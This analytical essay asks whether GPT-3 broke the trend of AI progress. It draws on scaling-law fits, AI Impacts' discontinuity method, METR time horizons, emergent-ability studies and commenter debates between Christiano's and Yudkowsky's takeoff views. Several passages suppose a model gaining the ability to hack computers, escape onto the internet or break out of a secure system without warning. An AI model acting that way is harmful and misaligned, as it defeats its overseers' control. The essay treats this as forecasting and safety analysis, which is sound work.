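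The web pages in that comparison come from OpenWebText2, a public imitation of the collection that Kaplan and colleagues used. Their text had about 4.3 characters per token. At that ratio, GPT-3's 0.62 bits per byte corresponds to a loss of about 1.86, which is 5% above the forecast. The refitted curve is 2% below the forecast. The close match in the table is therefore partly luck, and it is more accurate to say that GPT-3's loss was within several per cent of the January formula's prediction.

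The slope of the line is better evidence than its height, because changing the text mostly shifts the line up or down. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, the loss was higher than on the training text by a nearly constant amount, but it fell at almost the same rate as the models grew. Brown and colleagues trained all eight of their main models on the same mixture of text, and added six very small models to the graph, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The exponent was 0.048, close to the 0.050 in Kaplan and colleagues' January paper, and the line had no sharp bend at the largest model.

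Christiano had said that a large break in the trend from model size to performance would count in favour of Yudkowsky. GPT-3 did not show one. If model size is the only limit, the January formula for the loss is L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters. This gives 1.60 for GPT-3 if training continues until the loss stops falling, but OpenAI stopped well before that. According to Kaplan and colleagues' analysis, efficient training stops when the loss is about 10% above its final level, which for GPT-3 would again be 1.76.

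The formula also shows how large a break from the trend would have had to be. When Christiano proposed scaling laws as a test, he allowed for new ideas equivalent to perhaps 10 to 100 times as much computing. An idea equivalent to 10 times as much would have lowered GPT-3's loss to about 1.57, and one equivalent to 100 times as much would have lowered it to 1.40. The difference between 1.76 and 1.73 is equivalent to a factor of only about 1.4 in computing. The 5% discrepancy on OpenWebText2 is equivalent to a factor of about three, but there GPT-3 did worse than predicted. Even with the uncertainty about text, GPT-3 did not do radically better than its computing power implied.

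GPT-3 could have departed from the trend. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their formulas contradict each other at large scales, because efficient training adds data too slowly to support the losses predicted by the formula for compute. They estimated that the contradiction would appear at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, but said the point could be ten times higher or lower. GPT-3's training compute was inside that range, so its result was evidence about whether the trend would continue. Henighan and colleagues still found no sign of the floor that the loss must eventually reach because text cannot be predicted perfectly.

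Not all later models stayed on a line. In *Scaling Language Models*, DeepMind's smaller models lay roughly on a straight line, but Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, did noticeably worse than that line on many collections. The paper offers two possible explanations: Gopher had too little training, or the trend bends at that size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different conditions can produce different slopes. GPT-3 supports a scaling law in this limited sense. It gave people in 2020 good reason to extend the line a bit further, but much less reason to extend it all the way to superhuman AI.

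Kaplan and colleagues thanked Christiano and Cotra for discussions and feedback on drafts, so both knew about this kind of work before GPT-3 appeared. Their help with the paper doesn't show that either of them had made a forecast.

### Progress against the calendar

Finding out whether GPT-3 came early requires a record of how fast results had been improving from year to year, because Kaplan's formula does not include dates.

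A reader posted a Penn Treebank graph in the comments, and its last dip is GPT-3. The reader concluded that GPT-3 was a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one", because progress at the ordinary rate would have reached the same point in one or two more years. He suggested that OpenAI had seen an opportunity to put a lot of computing power into language models and get two years ahead of everyone else.

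AI Impacts compares jumps in very different technologies by measuring each one in years of progress at the previous rate. For a given measure of performance, it collects the successive records and fits a trend to the ones before the suspected jump. It then takes the difference between the new record and the value expected from the trend on that date, and divides it by the usual improvement per year. Suppose a record has been rising by 2 points a year, and a year after the last record a new system beats it by 10 points. The trend accounts for 2 of those points, so the jump is the other 8, or four years of progress.

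Measuring an improvement in years of earlier progress makes it possible to compare ships with chess programs, but the answer depends on the shape of the trend. The record perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 35.8 to 20.5 between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which came out about 15 months apart. In a hypothetical earlier trend, perplexity falls from 40 to 32 in a year. If that is a fall of 8 points a year, GPT-3's improvement was worth 1.9 years of progress, and the model arrived about eight months early. If it is a fall of 20% a year, the improvement was worth 2.5 years, and GPT-3 arrived about fifteen months early. The same problem affects any real graph with few points.

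The Penn Treebank is also a narrow basis for judging GPT-3. Brown and colleagues left out four other standard tests because their text came from Wikipedia, which was in GPT-3's training data, and a fifth because much of its text was in that data too. They kept the Penn Treebank because it is older than the modern internet. A lead of one or two years on this test is therefore a rough estimate from a single collection of text.

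A jump of one or two years is small, but measuring jumps in years can make even an enormous step look small when the field is moving fast. Another commenter imagined that the United States had secretly been running a Manhattan Project for AI and finished it the next day. He put its cost at about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the projects of the time. At the rate training runs were then growing, that ten-thousandfold increase equaled slightly under four years of progress. He thought it would not qualify as a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, and perhaps not even as a small one.

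He meant this as evidence that large discontinuities in AI are unlikely. It also shows a weakness in using years to judge takeoff. A model trained with 10,000 times as much compute as its rivals could be extremely dangerous, and people would not have four years to prepare for it. AI Impacts' measure is useful for checking whether a technology departed from its past trend, but if that trend was already very fast, staying close to it is not very reassuring.

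Carl Shulman nevertheless thought that AI Impacts' data favoured Christiano, and gave his reasons on 21 September 2021 in the chat published as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He said that AI Impacts had searched hard for big jumps, and that nuclear weapons were an extreme case even among those. The country with the most money to spend had built them, and much of the gain in military power per dollar came only with the hydrogen bomb and the decade after it. For measurable AI progress, such as game ratings or loss on a fixed test, he saw quite continuous improvement in hardware, and improvement in software that was of similar size and "not drastically jumpy (like 10 year gains in 1)". He expected measures that matter to large markets to be smoother still.

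GPT-3's lead on the Penn Treebank is well within Shulman's limit, though he gave no figure for language models in that passage. He had applied the same reasoning to Go, and said that the earlier trend there, together with DeepMind's much larger spending, was a big part of why he bet on AlphaGo before its match against Lee Sedol. He also said he already had the impression that jumps were rare, and that AI Impacts' work had made him more confident.

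Shulman also thought historical trends already include a normal amount of human failure. For example, people had failed to scale neural networks quickly over the past decade to the point where money limited model size. If he was right, a larger language model could have come earlier, and the trend by date partly reflects how slow people were to try. When OpenAI did try, the result could be ahead of that trend without any new discovery.

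A commenter in another thread objected to judging GPT-3 by a single graph. In his view, a jump in anything of strategic importance matters, and nobody can identify the one task that GPT-3 was about. A model might be on trend in perplexity but ahead of trend in reasoning, common sense, writing or programming. He did not think GPT-3 had made a jump in any important respect, but he argued that people can't rule one out by checking only the measure for which they have twenty years of records.

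The calendar test has a serious difficulty with few-shot learning, GPT-3's most unusual feature. There was hardly any record of language models doing tasks that way before 2020, and AI Impacts' method cannot produce a number without a trend from earlier results. The opposite danger is that someone who looks at enough measures will find a jump in one of them by chance and then call it the important one. The reader who posted the Penn Treebank graph found it a bit suspicious that the continuous quantity was always easy to measure and the discontinuous one always hard.

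Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that progress is a stack of S-shaped curves, each belonging to a method that improves quickly and then levels off. The overall line keeps rising only if somebody finds the next method in time. In Go, he said, the older search programs had stagnated and still could not approach human champions in 2021. A line drawn through those programs and AlphaGo describes the record but doesn't explain it. He thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the line did continue, to the surprise of nearly everyone who had dismissed simple scaling.

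Branwen and the gradualists therefore agreed about the loss curve. A defender of trend lines replied that the interesting claim in GPT-3 was that scaling trends would continue, whereas pessimists had expected them to break "based on weak arguments". GPT-3 most directly contradicted people who had said that scaling was finished. They are a different group from the people who expect a continuous takeoff, and Christiano's views have little in common with theirs.

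### Where METR's time horizons put GPT-2 and GPT-3

A newer series puts both models on one scale of practical ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers hire skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then run the model on the same tasks and estimate the horizon from a curve fitted to its success rate at each length. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take these people two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner.

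METR put GPT-2's horizon at 2 seconds and GPT-3's at 9 seconds. That is a 4.5-fold increase in about 15 months, or a doubling roughly every seven months. METR's fitted doubling time for the whole series from 2019 is 196 days, or about six and a half months. At that rate, GPT-2's 2 seconds would have grown to about 10 by the time GPT-3 appeared, so GPT-3 was about on the long-run trend or slightly below it.

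The steps after GPT-3 were less even. GPT-3.5 reached a time horizon of 36 seconds in March 2022, four times GPT-3's after nearly two years. A year later, the first version of GPT-4 reached about three and a half minutes, nearly six times GPT-3.5's horizon. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the figures from early 2026, found that the horizon grew about ten times a year from 2024, compared with about three times a year before then. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was slightly faster than three times a year. If the series shows a change of pace, it comes after 2023.

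GPT-2 and GPT-3 are nevertheless poor evidence on whether there was a jump, mainly because GPT-2 is the first model in METR's series. To tell whether progress sped up at GPT-3, we would need to know how fast time horizons were growing before GPT-2. Comparing the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 with the rest of the series shows only that it resembled later growth. The two models also helped determine the long-run trend they are being compared with.

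Nobody has checked the estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 against newer tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the series, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. It carried over the old estimates for both models without rerunning them, since they would have needed significant changes to the software through which a model uses tools. The new tasks cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. If GPT-3's estimate alone had fallen by 57%, its horizon would have been about 4 seconds, and the doubling time since GPT-2 would have been nearer 16 months than seven. The two estimates would more likely move in the same direction, but no one has tested this.

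Even rounding matters at such small numbers. A horizon given as 2 seconds could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. Rounding in both figures means the doubling time between the two models could be anywhere from about five and a half to eight and a half months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. If that error shifted every model equally, the ratio between GPT-2 and GPT-3 would stay the same, but an error confined to the shortest tasks would change it, because the figures for these two models depend on those tasks.

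The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for models as they get longer, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The time horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 are below this range, and GPT-4's is within it. Part of GPT-4's larger multiple may therefore have come from tasks in this range being similarly difficult, and its improvement may have been less exceptional than it appears from the raw figures. The shape of a time-horizon trend does not prove whether the underlying ability improved steadily or jumped.

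METR has since had more trouble at the other end of the scale, warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Progress from seconds to many hours in seven years is extremely fast, but it has been steady enough to fit a trend to. Christiano expects this kind of progress, although the series measures success on tasks, not economic output.

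### How far a smooth line bears on takeoff

GPT-3's place on the loss curve is evidence against one kind of jump, in which a discovery makes a model far better than its computing power would suggest. Shulman proposed such jumps as a sign that Yudkowsky's view was right. If it was, Shulman would expect "huge kinks in loss graphs" for automated programming or Putnam mathematics competition problems, caused by a local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer. Yudkowsky doubted that sharp drops in loss required anything so much bigger than the transformer, but agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's. He added that he was not predicting them for the next three years in particular, and that they became more likely as the end approached.

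That last qualification limits what GPT-3 can show. Suppose, for illustration, that Christiano's view implied a 95% chance of no kink at GPT-3 and Yudkowsky's implied 85%. Seeing no kink would then shift the odds toward Christiano's view by a factor of only about 1.1. The smooth curve would be strong evidence only if Yudkowsky had expected a kink as early as 2020, and he never said he did.

A smooth trend in loss against computing power also doesn't show how fast a takeoff would be. If AI systems began to design chips, raise money or run research much faster than people can, models could move down the same loss curve in months instead of years. Christiano's case against such a fast takeoff rests on his arguments about budgets and about weaker systems coming first, which GPT-3's loss does not test.

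One commenter gave a reason to expect smooth progress on one measure to carry over to others. On his version of the continuous view, the more effort people put into improving a measure, the more reliable its trend is. He expected people to put a great deal of effort into making AI powerful before any system could take over the world, so he expected power to increase steadily too. Another commenter offered Sputnik as a counterexample, because governments badly wanted to deliver payloads over longer distances and Sputnik was still, as he understood it, a big discontinuous jump in that distance. Language-model loss fits the first commenter's rule well, since researchers train models directly to reduce it, but few people in 2020 were working as hard, or as directly, on the abilities that worry Yudkowsky.

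Yudkowsky replied in the comments that smooth lines would be useful if people knew where on them the important events were. Someone who had watched several other planets develop AI could say at what loss a model starts to write working programs and at what loss it becomes dangerous, but nobody on Earth has such a record. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point about their own results. They wrote that smooth overall economic growth doesn't show which particular technologies are behind it, and that a smooth fall in loss may likewise hide what seem to be qualitative changes in ability.

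## Whether particular abilities jumped

A smooth loss curve doesn't show whether the abilities people noticed in GPT-3, such as adding numbers or picking up a task from its prompt, also arrived smoothly. Commenters argued about this at length under the first published chat between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Gwern Branwen thought nobody could learn much about the question from trend lines, and Yudkowsky adopted his argument.

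### Branwen's argument

Branwen measured the same loss in bits per character, using logarithms to base 2. He saw no obvious reason why a model scoring 0.80 on the Penn Treebank should be useful when one scoring 0.90 is largely useless and one scoring 0.95 is a toy. He then made up an interview with a forecaster who has only the graph. The interviewer asks at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), and whether few-shot learning will start at 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion parameters. The forecaster can only say how far the line will fall and what the computing will cost.

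Branwen challenged Matthew Barnett, the reader who had posted the Penn Treebank graph, to find anyone who had said in 2018 that a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave as GPT-2 did, and that few-shot learning would follow with another tenfold increase. Barnett could not, but he replied that this was a far more specific demand than asking whether some model would reach GPT-3's measured level. He added that he knew of nobody on Christiano's side who had ruled out GPT-3's abilities beforehand.

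Another commenter, Edouard Harris, also knew of no such predictions, but thought their absence was informative. He reasoned that anyone who could predict a model's abilities from its size could make a great deal of money, so if gradualists could do it, some of them presumably would have. The argument is fair, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky, who had no such predictions either.

Branwen had already raised the problem in his 2020 essay on GPT-3, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He wrote that the model's scores on standard tests would not lead a reader to expect the jokes and poems people were getting out of it. He also suggested how an ability such as arithmetic could appear suddenly. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding, so at first memorising is the easier way to reduce its error. But the training text contains far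 too many sums to memorise, and after enough examples the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them all. He thought there might be a phase transition at that point, an abrupt change like water freezing.

He also believed that the smooth overall loss curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs, which average out. If models gain a thousand small skills, each abruptly and at a different model size, and each skill removes a little of the error, the total error falls steadily as models grow.

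Michaud and colleagues developed a version of this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that predicting text requires some skills far more often than others, with the *k*-th most common skill needed at a frequency proportional to *k*^−(1+*a*), and that models learn the most common skills first. The loss that remains after *n* skills is the sum of all the later terms, which is roughly proportional to *n*^−*a*, a power law. If the number of skills a model can hold grows in proportion to its parameters, setting *a* to 0.076 gives the same exponent that Kaplan and colleagues had measured for model size. The team also examined the loss of real language models on individual pieces of text and found that, as the models grew, it fell abruptly on some pieces and gradually on others.

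Branwen's account is therefore mathematically sound, and some of the evidence fits it. But a sum of gradual improvements can produce the same smooth loss curve, so the curve cannot settle whether the important abilities appear abruptly. People have to look at the abilities themselves to find out.

One commenter accepted most of this but still defended the line, comparing it with the falling price of transistors. Nobody could have used a graph of transistor density to predict the density at which the iPhone would appear, but a person who trusted the graph would have been right to expect enormous changes. He thought GPT-3's loss was likewise a sign that the next model would be as surprising as the last. This is a good reason to take scaling seriously, but it doesn't help predict whether the next surprise will be a better chatbot or a model that can break into computers.

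### Milestones, and Christiano's answer

Yudkowsky said that Branwen's questions were part of the reason he had trouble betting with Christiano. He couldn't answer them, and thought that any of them might one day turn into an important break from trend. He wanted to forecast milestones, such as when humans would land on the moon, and knowing whether human brains had grown along a smooth curve for the past million years didn't help with that. He suspected "a shell game", in which abilities on the surface jump about, somebody points to a smooth line underneath, and everyone is then told to expect human-level AI to behave smoothly on the surface.

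He admitted that milestones of this kind are hard to name in advance. He could say only in hindsight that GPT-3 had begun to be useful through prompts alone.

Christiano called the complaint "totally bogus" and repeated his offer to forecast jobs, revenue or test scores. He said Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones, but was sceptical if Yudkowsky could propose none. Christiano said the sudden gains in ability that Branwen had listed seemed to be "basically measurement artifacts", and offered to predict whether any particular measurement would show the same effect.

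Barnett was suspicious that the supposed jumps were always in things that are hard to measure, but Harris answered that some abilities that jump, such as arithmetic, are easy to measure.

There was also evidence that surface quality can follow perplexity closely. A commenter on Barnett's side cited Google's 2020 paper on its chatbot Meena. Google had asked people to judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the percentages of replies that met each criterion. The averages for different versions of the chatbot lay close to a straight line when plotted against perplexity. The commenter expected most measures to behave like this, with exceptions such as arithmetic, and suggested that Yudkowsky pick such a measure and predict a jump in it.

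GPT-3 provides a similar case. Brown and colleagues had about 80 Americans per model try to distinguish short news articles written by people from ones written by the model. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest, 125-million-parameter model, and between 60% and 68% of the time with the next five. They were right 55% of the time with the 13-billion-parameter model and 52% with the full GPT-3, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Writing a passable news story is the sort of surface ability that Yudkowsky had in mind, and it would have impressed people in 2018. The ability improved gradually and somewhat unevenly as the models got larger, and the 13-billion-parameter model already had most of it.

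### Arithmetic

Arithmetic was the example both sides accepted. Brown and colleagues gave each model 2,000 random problems of each type, with worked examples in the prompt, and counted only exact matches as correct.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| 2-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
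| 3-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition | under 10% | 25.5% |
| 2-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Three single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | under 10% | 21.3% |

The six models with fewer than 13 billion parameters also did poorly on every arithmetic task. GPT-3 was not simply reciting memorized answers. When the team searched the training text for the three-digit problems, they found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, as one would expect if it was attempting the calculation.

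The steepest rise in the results, an apparent jump from under 10% to 94% on three-digit subtraction, falls in the widest size gap between successive models. GPT-3 is 13.5 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model, whereas each of the smaller models is about 1.7 to 2.8 times the size of the one before it.

Suppose that the 13-billion model got 10% of the three-digit additions right, the most it could have, and that each doubling in size multiplied the odds of a right answer by the same factor. That factor would have to be about 2.6 to reach 80.2% at GPT-3's size. A model of 26 billion parameters would then score 22%, one of 52 billion 43%, and one of 104 billion 66%. This climb is steep, but a developer who trained all the models in order would notice the ability improving before it reached GPT-3's level. Because of the gap in model sizes, the published scores are equally consistent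 with this pattern and with no improvement until 100 billion parameters, followed by a sudden jump.

Harris took an intermediate position. He said that every ability follows an S-shaped curve, which looks gradual if one zooms in far enough. But developers increase model size in large steps, so a single step can take an ability from the bottom of its curve to halfway up, as he thought had happened with arithmetic in GPT-3. He worried that the same could happen with a dangerous ability, and that nobody would see a weaker version first.

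This seems the best description of the arithmetic results. If the jump comes from the size of the step, the takeoff debate becomes one about how big the steps will be when AI is close to human level. Christiano's argument about budgets implies that they will be smaller by then. Developers can also train smaller models along the way, as OpenAI did, though even the largest of these was too small to show much.

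### Is the jump only in the scoring?

A small calculation makes Christiano's remark about measurement artefacts precise. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
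| 0.50 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 77% |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 30 percentage points to the score, and a further rise half as large, to 0.95, adds about 45. A model that improves steadily on each token will therefore seem to make almost no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly.

Christiano could say that nothing in this model has jumped, and that anyone who had recorded its accuracy per token could have extended the line. Yudkowsky could reply that a partly correct sum is useless. For a customer who needs whole answers, the product is useless at 3% and perhaps useful at 77%, so the jump is real in the sense he cares about. They would both be right about the example, because it assumes that accuracy per token improves steadily. We would need to check GPT-3's scores to see whether it resembles the example.

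Compounding errors across digits only partly explain why GPT-3 did worse on longer additions. If the answer to a three-digit addition is treated as three independent digits, GPT-3's score of 80.2% implies that it got each digit right about 93% of the time. At that rate, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit addition and 69% on five-digit addition. It actually scored 25.5% and about 9%. Its accuracy per digit was lower on longer sums, which this calculation doesn't account for.

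The jump between models also remains when the formula is applied. The 13-billion-parameter model scored under 10% on three-digit addition, so by the same reasoning it got each digit right less than 46% of the time. The error rate per digit therefore fell from at least 54% to about 7% in a single step up in model size. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size, average loss falls by less than a fifth over the same step. These figures are rough because digits are not independent, some sums have an extra digit, and GPT-3 often reads several digits as one token. Even so, they suggest that strict scoring exaggerated the jump but did not create all of it. GPT-3 improved far more at addition than at predicting text in general, as Branwen would expect.

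The scores also depend on how people prompt the model. On four-digit addition, the full GPT-3 scored 4.0% with only an instruction, 14.0% with one worked example, and 25.5% with many. On removing random punctuation from inside a word, it scored about 8%, 45% and 67% under the same three conditions. Someone who tested the punctuation task only with instructions would have concluded that the model could not do it, although with many examples it succeeded most of the time. This supports Christiano, since an apparent jump may come from a change in testing. It also makes the task of Branwen's forecaster harder, because she would have to predict which ways of prompting people will discover.

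### Finnveden's plots

One hard case may not represent the rest. In December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 came out, the researcher Lukas Finnveden looked at all the cases in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, plotting the scores of all eight models against their loss. He used loss instead of size because OpenAI had trained every model on the same amount of text, which was more than was efficient for the small ones and made them disproportionately good.

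To make different tests comparable, he rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best possible score. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the best possible score is 95%, a score of 60% becomes 0.5. He then grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and common sense.

Most of the categories improved at similar rates along fairly straight lines, which surprised him given how different the tasks were. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions chosen because earlier models got them wrong. On arithmetic and unscrambling, the models made no progress at first and then improved very fast. On ANLI, only the full GPT-3 showed the beginnings of improvement.

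Finnveden's plots of the tests in the GPT-3 paper contradict Branwen's later claim that scores on practical tasks are "all wildly jumpy" and that even laying them on top of one another barely gives a smooth curve. The paper's own graph of average performance bends upwards at the end largely because it gives every test equal weight, and ten of the tests are arithmetic, compared with about four or five in a typical category. When Finnveden gave each category equal weight, most of the bend disappeared.

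Finnveden concluded that GPT-3's performance was in line with what one would have predicted from the smaller models. He thought arithmetic and unscrambling had improved sharply because they are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick. He wrote that further scaling might surprise people if the tasks that transform society are equally narrow. But he expected most of the value to come from being good at a wide range of things, so he became less worried about surprises from scaling alone. He did not rule out a sudden advance in algorithms, and he noted that a sudden increase in spending could still cause a sudden increase in performance, as arguably happened with GPT-3.

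The curves were fitted to GPT-3's scores after the fact, but they predicted later models' scores in advance. Google's PaLM, a model of 540 billion parameters announced in April 2022, allowed a test of those predictions. In a follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, Finnveden compared PaLM's scores with the curves he had fitted to GPT-3's. PaLM was on trend in common sense and reading, above trend on a group of language-understanding tests called SuperGLUE, and below trend in question answering, Winograd puzzles and filling in missing words. Its average score was almost exactly on trend.

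That result supports the use of trend lines, but it is less precise than it sounds. Finnveden had to estimate PaLM's loss because Google did not report it, and he called the weights in his average arbitrary. He also pointed out that two years of better methods should have lifted PaLM above a curve fitted to GPT-3, so a result on the curve might be slightly disappointing. When he added GPT-4 in 2023, he had scores for only four tests. GPT-4 was above the curve on one, below it on two and close to it on the fourth, and the average was again on trend.

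These results favour Christiano on the broad average of existing tests. They are of little help in forecasting a single ability, where forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

### The argument over "emergence"

Researchers were already finding more cases like arithmetic during the 2021 exchanges. A commenter called RomanS reported early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tasks that Google and others had gathered from hundreds of contributors. He said the average score grew by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in model size between 10 million and 10 billion parameters. Beyond 10 billion, he said, the average grew much faster, and scores on some tasks jumped from near zero to almost human level.

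Another commenter suggested that the choice of tasks might explain the bend. Contributors would have found it dull to submit tasks that small models could already do, so most of the collection would be tasks on which only large models were starting to improve. The average score on such tasks bends upwards even if every ability follows the same ordinary S-curve. RomanS agreed that this was possible. He said the organisers had accepted nearly everything, but many contributors had been trying to think of the hardest text tasks they could.

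*PaLM* (Yitz 2022), a forum reference page, records Google's claim that PaLM also showed discontinuous jumps in ability as it grew. Google drew a line through the scores of two smaller versions, and the largest version beat that line by more than ten percentage points on about a quarter of the BIG-bench tasks. A line through two points is a weak forecast, but the largest version beat it by that much too often to dismiss the result. This is compatible with Finnveden's result for the same model, because his average covers older tests and lets gains and shortfalls cancel.

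In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic. They also found that on some BIG-bench tasks, the models' loss on the right answers improved with size even while their scores were no better than guessing.

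Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring caused the apparent jumps. They started from the calculation above, in which a steady gain on each token becomes a sharp gain on whole answers. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp rise became gradual. When they used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

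The result from Schaeffer and colleagues is close to what Christiano had said in 2021 and is the best evidence for his view of the spikes. It answers Branwen less completely, because it shows that people can find a smooth measure for an ability after the ability appears, while Branwen's forecaster needs to know beforehand what level of that measure makes the ability useful.

Later work also found thresholds that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported the loss and test scores of models of several sizes throughout training. Models with the same loss had similar scores, whatever their size. But on some tasks, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and only then began to rise, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Loss was thus a better guide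 to ability than Branwen had allowed, but researchers could locate the threshold only by training models past it.

### Forecasting a large model from small ones

The most direct test of the 2021 argument is to predict a large model's score before seeing it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, according to its 2023 technical report, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to predict performance on a set of programming problems. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate, which changes smoothly where the plain success rate may not. The same report describes a task on which larger models had been getting steadily worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given the wrong answer.

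Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried a wider range of tasks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first published in December 2024. They trained a set of small models, none larger than 1.3 billion parameters, with about 1% of the computing power needed for the target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used the small models to predict the loss that a larger model would have on the correct answers to a test, and then used that loss to predict its score. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both target models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because scores on those tests varied a lot during training.

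Success on selected tests does not show how often forecasting works in general. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, moved in the wrong direction, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Small changes to the set-up, such as measuring loss on a different collection of text, could alter the pattern.

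At the end of 2025, Krajewski and colleagues at Apple reported more success in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Instead of predicting loss first, they fitted scores directly to the computing power used in training, keeping the ratio of text to parameters fixed. A simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy described several popular tests well, on models of up to 17 billion parameters. It extrapolated better than two-step methods because in those an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

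Christiano's claim that people can forecast benchmark scores therefore holds for many tests, if the small models already do slightly better than guessing and the developer trains the large model in the same way. The 39% figure supports Branwen and Yudkowsky, who doubted that anyone could predict performance on a given task from a falling loss. None of these studies examines what Branwen thought most important, because they all forecast scores on tests that already existed, and in 2018 hardly anyone had a test for few-shot learning.

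### From one ability to many

A commenter called ESRogs argued that AI's effect on the world might grow smoothly even if single abilities sometimes jump. Doing anything useful takes many skills, so when a model suddenly masters one, another becomes the bottleneck. Unless all the skills jump together, overall usefulness rises in many small steps.

ESRogs's case for smooth usefulness depends on the skills arriving at different times. If a job needs ten skills and a model performs each correctly 90% of the time, it completes the job 35% of the time. Raising each skill to 99% raises the completion rate to 90%. Steady improvement in every skill can therefore make a whole job possible quite quickly, much as in the five-token example. Finnveden found that most kinds of test were improving together and at similar rates, which gives less reason to worry about surprises on any one test but weakens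 ESRogs's case.

The argument about bottlenecks doesn't refute Harris's worry either. An ability such as breaking out of a secure computer system could matter enormously even if the model remained poor at most jobs, and it would barely change Finnveden's average.

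## Whether becoming a saleable product was a jump

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 as an online service, charging by the amount of text processed. It had released GPT-2 for anyone to download. Some commenters on the 2021 chats thought this difference mattered more than any test score. Christiano defines a gradual takeoff by the growth of world output, so revenue is also closer than perplexity to what he means.

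### From no revenue to some

The commenter Vaniver made the argument in reply to Matthew Barnett's Penn Treebank graph, calling such graphs "straight lines in the wrong variables". If GPT-3 was the first language model anyone had sold successfully, he argued, a graph of revenue from such models would stay at zero for years and start rising shortly after GPT-3 appeared. Vaniver accepted that perplexity mattered, since a model with GPT-2's score would probably not have sold as GPT-3 did. But nobody knew beforehand what score would make a model worth buying. Branwen had made a similar objection about abilities.

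Vaniver also described a graph that would have satisfied him. It plots the playing strength of Go programs, with a horizontal line at the strength of human professionals. The point where the two meet shows when programs will start to win, so the graph predicts the jump in wins. The perplexity graph had no such line.

His premise needs some qualification, as he admitted. GPT-2's lack of revenue was partly OpenAI's choice, and TabNine, a commercial code-completion tool, released a version based on GPT-2 in July 2019. GPT-3 was new in that customers could rent one general model and direct it with a prompt. Another commenter had not heard of any earlier company selling text completion by the token, though he added that this was obviously not a purely technical discontinuity.

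Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue when it first sells. He expected GPT-3's revenue to grow fairly continuously after that, like that of many other products. He thought the first sale would be relevant to takeoff only if going from no revenue to some were important in itself, and he did not think it was.

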